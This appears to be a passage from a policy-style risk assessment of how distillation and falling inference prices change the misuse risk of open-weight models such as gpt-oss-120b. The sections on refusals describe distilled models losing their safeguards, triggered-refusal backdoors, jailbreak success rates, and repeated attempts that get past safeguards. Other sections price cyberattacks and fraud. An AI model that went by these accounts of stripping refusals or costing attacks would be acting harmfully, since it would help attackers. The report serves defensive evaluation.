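In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and six models distilled from it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company made the distilled models by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1. The company did not use reinforcement learning on these models.

| Model | Parameters | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
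|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student | 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (for comparison) | Undisclosed | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

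The 14-billion-parameter student is about 2 percent of R1's size but reached 87 percent of R1's mathematics score. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes up 28 gigabytes and fits on one consumer graphics card, whereas R1 needs eight high-end processors. The smallest student did much better than GPT-4o in mathematics, but it scored only 9 points above chance on a four-option science test.

Some of these gains might have come without R1, because the Qwen and Llama models were already capable and other training could have improved them. DeepSeek checked this by training the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with reinforcement learning and no teacher. One way to use such a control is to calculate how much of the gap between it and the teacher the student closed:

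share of gap closed = (student − control) / (teacher − control)

The control scored 47.0 in mathematics, 40.2 in programming and 55.0 in science. The student therefore closed 78 percent of the gap in mathematics, 66 percent in programming and 43 percent in science. Distillation seems to have passed on knowledge less well than methods of working, though one pair of models is weak evidence for a general rule.

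Later student models learn from much stronger teachers. *TraceForge* (2026) describes a way to distill reasoning from closed models that hide it. A separate program takes the teacher's answer and generates plausible reasoning that leads to it, in the style of the student's own model family. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen student trained this way on Claude Fable 5's answers beat one trained on Fable 5's own traces at nearly every checkpoint. A student trained on the answers and traces of Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model in its own family, scored 21 and 35 points lower on two benchmarks. Hiding a teacher's reasoning therefore gives less protection than companies may have hoped. People who want a good small model also have less reason than in 2025 to choose gpt-oss-120b as its teacher.

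### Which capabilities carry over

A student model can gain knowledge of a subject from unrelated text. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models on school science questions, then had them write number sequences. A small Qwen student trained only on those numbers improved from 50.0 to 56.3 percent on other questions from the same test. When a teacher without the science training wrote the numbers, the student's score fell to 47.4 percent. Two Gemma students barely changed, although one already scored higher than its teacher.

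The teacher and student models came from the same model families, and a few points on a school test are very different from practical help with a weapon. Still, an assessor can't conclude that a student model lacks dangerous knowledge just because its training text looks harmless.

#### The case of Kimi K3

Short reasoning tests can be a poor guide to cyber ability. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is an example. On the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, its GPQA Diamond score is 93.5 percent, against 92.6 for Claude Fable 5. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a large gap on harder cyber tasks in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026):

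| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to run arbitrary code | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes ran only some of their tests, and they switched off the US models' external safeguards to measure what those models could do at full ability.

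The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench averages and suggests distillation as a possible explanation for the gap. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for hacking help, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of exploit development. If K3 was trained on them, it could have learned Claude's general skills without its cyber skills.

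Neither institute tested that explanation, and their assessment doesn't mention distillation. The accusation may be correct, but the scores don't establish it. A model trained without a teacher could show the same pattern if its developer spent more effort on general programming than on exploits. To show that distillation was the cause, researchers would need to train two students that differ only in whether their data includes the teacher's exploit work.

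Other tests provide some evidence against the missing-data explanation. For *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security firm Irregular ran K3 on its own machines and found it strong on short technical tasks, including browser exploitation and memory corruption. Anthropic's filters would presumably have blocked many answers to such tasks too. K3 was also the first open-weight model to solve a task in Irregular's suite of long attack scenarios, but it solved none of the hardest research tasks. Irregular attributes the remaining gap more to unreliability over long tasks than to missing knowledge.

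The weakness didn't last long either. According to UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), K3's successor performed about as well as a leading closed model from June 2026 on three new simulated networks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot had removed hacking data before publishing that model's weights. Developers' choices of data therefore also affect a model's cyber ability, regardless of what it learned from a teacher.

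K3 illustrates that a student model with excellent general scores may still lack a dangerous skill, and that a later version can acquire it within months. K3 is not an example of distillation making a dangerous model cheap to run, because it has 2.8 trillion parameters.

### What happens to refusals

Distilled models often stop refusing requests that their starting models refused. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they came from. On one set of adversarial prompts, the distilled models resisted 20 percent of attacks, while the originals resisted 80 percent. Another group of models, fine-tuned on reasoning traces, refused 83 percent of harmless moral questions, up from less than 1 percent. A distilled model can therefore refuse more often overall while becoming less safe.

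The teacher model may have few refusals for a distilled model to learn. Without its external filter, DeepSeek-R1 gave unsafe answers to 25 percent of DeepSeek's own safety questions, and to 86 percent when the company added jailbreak instructions.

A student model may not learn even a reliable refusal from its teacher if the training text never shows it. Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers to refuse any request containing a trigger, such as a particular combination of words. The teachers refused at least 99 percent of these requests, but students trained on their written output refused no more than 3 percent. Students trained on the teachers' full probabilities for ordinary written prompts refused between 19 and 85.5 percent of requests containing the trigger. These refusals were artificial, but safety refusals also depend on the request. Mathematics questions don't call for refusal,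 so a student trained on a teacher's answers to them has little chance to learn when to refuse.

A teacher's general attitude to harm seems to transfer more easily. *Imprinting* (2026) compares students of teachers that tended to accept harm with students of teachers that tended to avoid it, across six teacher-student pairings. With a Qwen teacher, students became less averse to harm if their teacher accepted it and more averse if their teacher avoided it, while all of them improved on a general knowledge test. The effect was weaker with a Mistral teacher. Distilling from a copy of gpt-oss-120b with its safeguards removed may therefore produce a more permissive student, even if the training tasks are harmless.

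*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) also found that student models showed unsafe behaviour nobody could have spotted in their training data. The paper recommends testing how both teacher and student behave in ambiguous situations, since inspecting the data isn't enough. It covers four kinds of behaviour in models with up to 32 billion parameters.

Refusals in distilled models may also be easier to get around. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that refusal in the 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 depended heavily on the first sentence of its reasoning, while gpt-oss-20b reached its decision more gradually. The paper suggests distillation as one possible cause, but the two models differ in many other ways.

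An assessor should presume that a distilled or pruned model's refusals need retraining until tests show otherwise. Nvidia's reinforcement learning for gpt-oss-puzzle-88B covered mathematics, programming and general reasoning, and high scores in those subjects are not evidence that the model still refuses harmful requests.

### A procedure for testing offspring

1. **Find the offspring.** Search hosting sites for models whose descriptions name the teacher, and for published collections of its answers, since one collection can train many students. Hosting sites often list a student under the model it started from, so a search of the teacher's own page will miss some.
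2. **Choose the important ones.** Start with popular models that run on cheaper hardware than the teacher, and any trained on biology, chemistry or hacking material.
3. **Remove refusals before measuring capability.** Otherwise a student that declines to answer looks like one that doesn't know how.
4. **Run the teacher's hazard tests.** For gpt-oss-120b these are the same tests as for its quantized copies. Give teacher and student the same tools, time and number of attempts.
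5. **Test an undistilled model of the same size.** The ideal control starts from the same base model and receives the same amount of training on data from another source.

The control matters because gains that look like inheritance can have other causes. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that random controls often matched or exceeded the accuracy gains credited to distillation, and that students disproportionately picked up their teachers' mistakes. So if a student gives the same unusual wrong answers as gpt-oss-120b and the control doesn't, the student probably learned from gpt-oss-120b.

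Suppose the teacher solves 50 percent of a set of hacking challenges, the student 40 percent and the control 15 percent. The student has closed 71 percent of the gap between the control and the teacher, so it has inherited most of the teacher's advantage. If an unrelated model of the same size reaches 42 percent a year later, the student still inherited its ability, but the teacher's release no longer adds much risk through that student. The assessor should therefore test both a control from the time the student was trained and a current model of the same size.

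These comparisons need more questions than tests of quantized copies do, because a student and a control disagree more often than a model and its quantized copy. If the student's and control's results differ on 40 percent of questions, reliably detecting a 10-point gap takes about 310 questions. An assessor who can't afford to train a control can use the student's starting model instead, but the measured gap will then include any benefit from extra training in general.

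The pruned versions of gpt-oss-120b are the natural ones to test first because they are easy to trace and keep much of the original network. At the original's 4.25 bits per weight, the 88-billion-parameter version would take about 47 gigabytes, too much for a 48-gigabyte workstation card once the user adds any text. HyperNova-60B, a compressed version by Multiverse Computing that Bercovich and colleagues used for comparison, would fit comfortably at about 32 gigabytes. Testers should therefore check it for hazards before the larger model, though further quantization could shrink either one. The next models to test are the 12-billion-parameter students trained on gpt-oss traces, with the same base models trained on R1's traces as a ready-made control.

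### Whose assessment has gone out of date

A distilled model can have several teachers. The student in *TraceForge* was a Qwen base model trained on answers from Claude and reasoning in the style of Qwen. Fortune (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. A model can also learn from a teacher by accident. DeepSeek found many answers written by OpenAI's models in the web pages it used to train R1's base model, so models distilled from R1 may have learned a little from OpenAI's models too.

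If such a student turns out to be dangerous, it may be unclear which developer's assessment was wrong. An assessor with access to the training data could retrain the student without one teacher's answers and see how far its score falls, but the result can be misleading when the teachers' contributions overlap. Suppose a base model scores 20 percent on a hazard test. Training it on answers from either teacher A or teacher B alone raises the score to 35, and training it on both raises the score to 38. Removing either teacher from the mixture lowers the score by only 3 points, so neither appears to matter, although together they added 18. The assessor could instead average each teacher's contribution when it is added first (15 points) and when it is added second (3 points), which gives 9 points for each.

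Few outsiders will have the data for such an experiment. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are modified in many stages, often in several countries, which makes it hard to tell who is accountable for harm. Records of which teachers a student learned from would help, and *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* argues that they should be part of any distilled agent's safety case.

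If a dangerous student model can run on a consumer graphics card, the assessor should revisit every known parent's assessment that relied on high running costs, even if it's unclear how much each parent contributed or no single parent supplied most of the ability. Legal responsibility is a separate matter. For gpt-oss-120b, the relevant assumption is that people with few resources can't do much harm with an altered version. A student that gives novices meaningful help would contradict that assumption if the assessor found, using the control, that gpt-oss-120b had contributed. If the control did just as well, the assessor should count the finding in the estimate of what other models already make possible.

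## Working out what an attacker gains from more attempts

gpt-oss-120b costs roughly a third as much to run as it did at release, so the same money now buys three times as many attempts at a task. The number of extra successes depends on how likely each attempt is to work. Extra attempts are worthless if the model can't do the task at all, and nearly worthless if it usually succeeds on the first try.

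### Attempts and cost per success

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

When the price of an attempt falls to a third, the same budget buys 300 attempts instead of 100. If *p*, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is 1 percent, this raises the chance of at least one success from 63 percent to 95 percent. If *p* is one in 10,000, the chance rises only from 1 percent to 3 percent. If *p* is 50 percent, the extra attempts add almost nothing, because ten attempts are already almost certain to include a success.

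A success takes 1/*p* attempts on average. If each attempt costs *c*, the expected cost per success is

*c* / *p*

Halving the price of each attempt saves an attacker as much as doubling the success rate would. Irregular proposed measuring the average cost per success in tests by dividing the cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes.

The attacker also has to find out which attempts worked. If checking each one costs *v*, the cost per success becomes (*c* + *v*)/*p*. Someone looking for flaws in a program can run a copy and see whether it crashes, so *v* is close to zero. But if an attempt costs $0.43 in tokens and reading the result takes $5 worth of someone's time, cutting the token price to a third reduces the cost per success by only 5 percent.

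### Why gains slow down on real tasks

The formula describes one task, but a test covers many, and some are far harder than others. Suppose that on a test of 100 tasks, the model has a 50 percent chance of success per attempt on 40 tasks, a 1 percent chance on 30 and no chance on the other 30.

| Attempts at each task | Solved out of the 40 easy tasks | Solved out of the 30 hard tasks | Solved out of the 30 impossible tasks | Total |
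|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.3 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 40 | 3 | 0 | 43 |
| 100 | 40 | 19 | 0 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

The average success rate on one attempt is about 20 percent. With that average, the formula would predict 90 solved tasks after ten attempts, more than twice the true number.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts for testing models' safeguards. On any single task, the chance that all *k* attempts failed shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. Across all the tasks, the unsolved share shrank much more slowly, roughly in proportion to *k*^(−*b*). They proved that, for large *k*, this happens when the number of tasks with success rate *p* varies as *p*^(*b*−1) near zero. A small *b* means that many tasks are extremely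 hard. If *b* is 0.3 and 40 percent of tasks are still unsolved, three times as many attempts would cut that to 29 percent, ten times as many to 20 percent and a hundred times as many to 10 percent.

The average success rate of attacks on one model, Llama 3 8B, rose faster than this because repeated attempts got past its safeguards on every prompt, so no group of very hard prompts slowed the rise.

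*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) fitted curves of this kind to repeated attempts and found that models from the same family had curves of similar shape. A reassessor could therefore use a related model's curve as a first guess. Schaeffer and colleagues instead forecast the curve from an estimate of how success rates vary between tasks. In their simulations, this took 100 to 10,000 times less computing than fitting the curve directly.

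Gains can also slow down because attempts resemble one another. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) shows that either a mixture of easy and hard problems or correlation between attempts can cause this slowdown. If a model keeps making the same mistake, an attacker may do better by changing the instructions than by paying for more tries. If the task is too hard, switching targets may be the only option.

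Many attackers can choose their targets. Someone who wants any exploitable flaw can abandon a difficult program after a few failures and try another, so the cost of the easiest successes matters more to them than the average cost over a whole test. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) proposes a method for solving more problems on a fixed budget, and finds that the method keeps its advantage with an unreliable checker as long as the checker's rates of false alarms and missed successes add up to less than one.

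### Pricing OpenAI's 367 attempts

OpenAI's estimate that gpt-oss-120b would need 367 attempts to reach 75 percent success on professional hacking challenges comes from a modified version of the formula. Wallace and colleagues fitted

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

where a value of *α* below 1 makes each extra attempt count for less. The study doesn't give the fitted values. If *p* were 10 percent, independent attempts would reach 75 percent success after 14 tries, and needing 367 would imply an *α* of about 0.44. On that curve, a budget that bought 122 attempts at release would have given 58 percent success. The same budget now buys about 367 attempts and gives 75 percent.

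The estimate of 367 attempts is uncertain. OpenAI's reported scores came from 16 runs per challenge, so the estimate probably extrapolates far beyond the data. The fitted formula also assumes that the success rate eventually reaches 100 percent. If the model can never solve some of the challenges, reaching 75 percent would take more attempts than estimated and may be impossible.

Suppose an agent makes 50 tool calls per attempt and rereads an average of 50,000 tokens of instructions and earlier results each time, for a total of 2.5 million tokens. If 5 percent of the tokens are output, an attempt cost about $0.43 at the likely launch price of gpt-oss-120b, and 367 attempts cost $158. After a threefold price fall, the 367 attempts cost $53.

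| Assumption | 367 attempts at release | In November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Base case, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt | $158 | $53 |
| 250,000 tokens per attempt | $16 | $5 |
| 50 million tokens per attempt | $3,170 | $1,060 |
| Half the tokens are output | $344 | $115 |
| Running cost fell only 1.5 times | $158 | $106 |
| Running cost fell 5 times | $158 | $32 |
| Ten times as many attempts needed | $1,580 | $528 |

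An attacker who avoids hosting companies would pay more. One H100 processor rented at $2 an hour would take about four days and cost $196 if it ran at the full rate that SemiAnalysis measured. The real cost would be higher because long texts leave room in memory for only a few attempts at once.

Wallace and colleagues thought this many attempts might be feasible for well-resourced attackers working in a sandbox, a private copy of the software where nobody is watching. At these prices, an attacker with one target didn't need to be well resourced, even at release. This holds in every row of the table but depends on the challenges resembling real targets.

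Price matters more to someone with many targets. Making 367 attempts on each of 10,000 programs would have cost $1.58 million at release, which is within the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for its simulated attacker. The same attempts would now cost about $528,000. With $50,000, an attacker could have made that many attempts on each of 316 programs at release, and could do so on about 950 now.

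Wallace and colleagues also thought that needing 367 attempts would deter attackers who want to stay unseen on live systems. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of alerting the defenders, an attacker has only a 2.5 percent chance of making all 367 unnoticed, and cheaper tokens don't improve those odds.

### What newer models cost on hacking tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published costs for newer open-weight models. It tested them on 70 short hacking tasks, allowing five attempts at each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The tasks ranged from 18 that suit somebody with a technical background but little security experience to 8 that usually call for at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as Claude Opus 4.5. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares their costs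 at the developers' advertised prices:

| Models compared | Cost per short task | Cost of a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | $6.12 and $15.17 | $46 and $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 | $0.28 and $12.50 | $1.19 and $85 |

AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so the actual costs may have been different. The average price per token from one kind of test also can't safely be applied to the other. At the network test's average price, five full attempts at a short task with Opus 4.6 would cost $10.63, less than the $15.17 in the table, probably because the short tasks used a more expensive mix of tokens.

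The cost per short task covers only tasks that both models solved every time. On those tasks *p* is close to 1, so an attempt costs nearly the same as a success. On harder tasks, the cheaper model may fail more often and lose some of its cost advantage. V4-Pro's network run costs about a seventieth as much as Opus 4.5's, so V4-Pro could succeed one-seventieth as often and still cost the same per success. But it must be able to finish the attack sometimes, and on average it didn't get as far through the network as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than either Opus.

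A few successes give only a rough estimate of how many runs an attacker needs. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten runs of the same network attack, which suggests ten runs per success. But the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate is about 0.3 to 45 percent, so a success could take anywhere from 2 to 400 runs. The two best closed models listed by UK AISI and CAISI succeeded in six and seven of ten runs.

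When *p* is zero, cheaper attempts don't help an attacker. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on a set of long attack scenarios that Irregular uses, so a hundred times as many attempts would probably have achieved little. New models can change this suddenly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt.

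The price of a particular hack can also fall quickly because newer models are better at it. *The falling cost of a hack*, by the security company Xint, reports that no model the company tried in May 2026 could find a certain critical flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. One model found it for $43 in July, and another for $4 in September. Xint sells automated security testing and chose a single flaw, so its figures may not be typical. They also show the falling price of a capability, which can happen without any given model becoming cheaper to run.

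### Longer attempts

When a model becomes cheaper to run, an attacker can spend the savings on longer attempts instead of more attempts. Longer attempts give an agent time to explore, notice mistakes and recover from them, so it can solve tasks that it would never solve in many short attempts.

AISI and Irregular tested the effect of higher limits on hacking tasks. AISI raised its usual limit to 50 million tokens, and Irregular raised its to 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models from November 2025 onwards could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. For about 8 percent of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Runs at the higher limit cost around $10 on average, and none cost more than $60.

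The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. If the price falls threefold, the same money covers 1.6 more doublings. A tenfold fall covers 3.3 and a hundredfold fall covers 6.6. If this pattern holds, a hundredfold fall adds only about four times as many percentage points as a threefold fall.

Longer attempts also use more tokens, so they can raise the success rate and still use more tokens per success. AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate rises from 5 percent at 2 million tokens to 30 percent at 50 million. The short attempts use 40 million tokens per success, and the long ones use 167 million. If the model has a 5 percent chance on every task, 25 short attempts use the same 50 million tokens as one long attempt and succeed 72 percent of the time, rather than 30 percent. But if the model always solves 5 percent of the tasks and never solves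 the others in a short attempt, repeating short attempts gains nothing.

Anyone reassessing a model needs results for individual tasks at several budgets. AISI found that the cost per success first fell as budgets grew, then rose when models spent the extra tokens on approaches that had already failed. The lowest cost per success is a reasonable estimate of what a careful attacker would pay for each success.

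How much an attacker gains from more attempts depends on the kind of work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared models on seven benchmarks, using budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens. Larger budgets helped on hacking, advanced mathematics and command-line work. Separate parallel attempts helped most with medical and expert-knowledge questions, which the models answered without tools, and least with tasks where an agent had to make lasting changes to a computer system.

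On the medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and least where feedback is weak, late or missing.

The same analysis found that the number of tokens a task needs grows almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A task that takes a person a minute uses thousands of tokens, an hour-long task uses millions, and a week-long task uses billions. Raising one recent model's limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of hacking tasks it could complete 80 percent of the time from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

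A low token limit can make a model look unreliable when it only needs more tokens. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the model also solved the sixth on every attempt once the institute removed the limit.

These studies didn't include gpt-oss-120b, and they probably overstate what it would gain from a larger budget. AISI saw smaller improvements in models released before November 2025, and gpt-oss-120b came out that August. A larger budget alone also wouldn't fix its tendency to give up too early. The most useful missing measurement is its success rate on OpenAI's professional challenges at 10 million and 50 million tokens per attempt.

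### What limits different kinds of harm

#### Searching code

Searching code for flaws fits the simple formulas most closely. The attacker can work in private, repeat the search without penalty and have a computer check many of the results. If the price falls to a third, the same budget covers three times as many programs, although repeated searches of a program with no findable flaw still yield nothing. Defenders can use the same savings to search their own code first.

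Finding more flaws doesn't lead directly to more successful attacks, because a flaw harms nobody until somebody uses it. As of early November 2026, experts had seen a surge in flaws found but no matching rise in their exploitation (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

#### Personalised fraud

Fraudsters can also repeat their attempts cheaply, but the price of tokens hardly limited short messages even when the model was released. If the model reads 2,000 tokens of background on each person and writes a 700-token message, a million messages would have cost $720 in tokens at the likely launch price and would cost $240 now. Obtaining contact details, getting messages past spam filters and collecting the money probably cost much more.

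Token costs matter more in long conversations because the model processes the earlier text again before every reply. A conversation with 100 replies of 150 tokens each, and an average of 5,000 tokens of earlier text to process before each reply, would have cost about 8.4 cents at release and would cost 2.8 cents now. A fraudster who makes $500 from each victim would have covered the token bill at release if one conversation in 6,000 succeeded. Now one in 18,000 is enough, so the fraudster can profit from approaching people who are less likely to fall for the fraud.

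#### Attacks on monitored systems

When attacking a live network, a failed attempt can alert the defenders. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure leads the defenders to shut the attacker out with probability *d*. The chance of getting in before that happens is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

When *p* is 1 percent and *d* is 5 percent, the attacker gets in 17 percent of the time. The formula doesn't include the price of an attempt, so making attempts a hundred times cheaper wouldn't change this result, but a better model or a stealthier method would. AISI's simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the cost per success measured there probably understates the cost on a well-monitored network.

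The formula applies to one chosen target. An attacker who doesn't care which organisation they break into can move on to another after being shut out. Cheaper tokens let such an attacker try more organisations, and those with weak monitoring are the most exposed.

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency partly attributed attackers' lower costs to cheap, capable open models. It found that the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses and were easy to detect, but warned that future tools might be stealthier. The report doesn't separate the effect of lower prices from the effects of better models and new attack software, so it can't show how much of the rise came from price.

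#### Biological work

Anyone trying to cause biological harm needs materials, practical skill and time in a laboratory. A model's advice might reduce the skill required, but whether it does depends much more on the quality of the advice than on the cost of running the model. Laboratory experiments are also slow, so a person can't test hundreds of suggestions the way a computer can test hundreds of programs.

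If tokens make up a share *s* of a project's total cost and their price falls by a factor of *f*, the total cost falls by the fraction *s*(1 − 1/*f*). If tokens are 1 percent of the total, even free tokens would save only 1 percent. A cheaper model could still give advice to more people, but each of them would face the same practical obstacles.

### When a lower price changes the verdict

The table below applies three price falls to gpt-oss-120b's likely launch price. The threefold fall is the central estimate for November 2026. The verdict changes if a group can now afford the tokens but could not at release. For illustration, the table assumes that an individual can spend $20,000 and a small criminal group $200,000. The two network rows use the same $0.43 per attempt as the 367-attempt estimate.

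| Harm | Token cost at release | 3 times cheaper | 10 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper | Does the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching 10,000 programs, 367 attempts each | $1.58 million | $528,000 | $158,000 | $15,800 | For small groups at 10 times, and for individuals at 100 |
| One million personalised messages | $720 | $240 | $72 | $7 | No, since individuals could already afford them |
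| One million long fraudulent conversations | $84,000 | $28,000 | $8,400 | $840 | For individuals at 10 times |
| 12 attempts on each of 10,000 weakly monitored networks | $51,800 | $17,300 | $5,200 | $520 | For individuals at 3 times, if the model can carry out the attack |
| 367 attempts on one well-monitored network | $158 | $53 | $16 | $1.60 | No, since detection is the main limit |
| Biological work | A small part of the total | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller | No, since materials, skill and laboratory time are the main limits |

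Only the verdict on attacking weakly monitored networks changes when the price falls threefold, and that attack depends on an ability that gpt-oss-120b did not show in OpenAI's simulated networks. A more capable open-weight model at the same price would change that verdict immediately.

The conclusion about code search depends on how many programs the attacker searches. Searching 1,000 programs would have cost $158,000 at release, which a small group could already have afforded, and an individual could afford it after a tenfold fall in cost. The conclusion also depends on OpenAI's extrapolated figure of 367 attempts per program. If real programs need ten times as many, searching 10,000 programs would still cost $158,000 after a hundredfold fall, which a small group could afford but an individual could not.

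## Estimating who can now run the model and what it adds to the alternatives

When a model becomes cheaper to run, the only new attackers are people who wanted to misuse it but couldn't afford to. A reassessor has to estimate how many such people there are and how much gpt-oss-120b helps them beyond what other models offer. Nobody counts would-be attackers, so neither estimate can be precise, but both can show whether the risk has risen or fallen.

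### Tiers of skill and money

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers. Ordinary users run the model with ready-made software, without altering its weights. Skilled developers have one machine and can fine-tune a model with public tools. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors, like the attacker OpenAI simulated, have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to an AI developer's.

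These tiers don't include budgets. Zhang supplies them in a taxonomy that sets its boundaries mainly by what past attacks cost, in 2026 dollars:

| Tier | Budget | Past operation in this range | AI spending in this range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Under $1,000 | Stabbing of a British member of parliament in 2010 (at most $75) | A subscription to a leading closed model |
| Low | $1,000 to $50,000 | Attempted bombing of German trains in 2006 | Heavy use of hosted models |
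| Moderate | $50,000 to $1 million | The September 11 attacks (about $900,000) | A group of processors for fine-tuning |
| High | $1 million to $10 million | Campaigns by the Conti ransomware group | Fine-tuning on the scale OpenAI simulated |
| Substantial | Over $10 million | Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme (about $69 million) | Training a leading model from scratch |

The lower boundaries are based mainly on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The plotters may have had more money than they spent. Zhang calls the top tier preliminary because few cases cost that much.

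Zhang rates technical skill separately, since a rich group may not know how to run a model. A "Basic" actor can only prompt a model through an existing service or program. An "Intermediate" actor can run and quantize a model without outside help, but only an "Expert" can retrain the weights.

### Three ways to run gpt-oss-120b

The cheapest way to start is to pay a hosting company by the token. On launch day Groq, which runs models on its own chips, charged $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.75 per million output tokens. A Princeton University benchmark page, *GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025)*, lists $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output, which matches the likely launch price. At the page's prices, $1,000 bought about 2.7 billion tokens if half were output. After a threefold fall in price, it buys about 8 billion.

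If a host refuses to serve a copy of the model with its safeguards removed, the user can rent a processor and load the copy on it, which takes Intermediate skill. At an illustrative $2 an hour, $1,000 rents an H100 processor for 500 hours, or about three weeks.

An H100 costs about $25,000 to buy by Solaiman and colleagues' estimate and about $40,000 by Zhang's, but a private user didn't need one even when the model was released. The model takes up about 65 gigabytes, so it fits in a desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory shared with the graphics chip. Such computers sold for a few thousand dollars in 2025. If the memory delivers 250 gigabytes a second, the computer can generate at most about 80 tokens a second for one user, which is enough for private conversations but slow for bulk work.

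| Way of running the model | Lowest tier that could afford it in August 2025 | Lowest tier in November 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Minimal | Minimal | The same money buys about three times as many tokens. |
| Rented processor | Minimal | Minimal | Better software and newer chips produce more tokens per dollar. |
| Owned hardware | Low | Low | Copies compressed to 2 or 3 bits fit on cheaper cards but may lose ability. |

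Even the poorest financial tier had access to gpt-oss-120b from the start, but over those fifteen months each tier became able to do more with it. Trying 367 attacks on each of 10,000 programs cost $1.58 million in tokens at release, which only the High tier could afford. It now costs $528,000, which the Moderate tier can afford. A million long fraudulent conversations cost $84,000 at release, which required at least the Moderate tier's budget. They now cost $28,000, which the Low tier can afford.

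A change of tier can make a drop in cost look larger than it is. The cost of making 12 attempts on each of 10,000 networks also moved from Moderate to Low, but it was originally $51,800, barely above the boundary. The million conversations count as Low at $28,000, but an individual with $20,000 still can't afford them. A reassessor should therefore report the dollar amounts as well as the tiers.

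### How newer models reach consumer hardware

A gaming card can't hold the published version of gpt-oss-120b, but it can run newer models that do similar work. In August 2025 Epoch AI compared leading models with open ones small enough to run on a single top gaming card, which then cost under $2,500. The small models performed as well as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which LG AI Research released in July 2025, scored 74 percent on the GPQA Diamond science questions, compared with 75 percent for OpenAI's o1 from December 2024.

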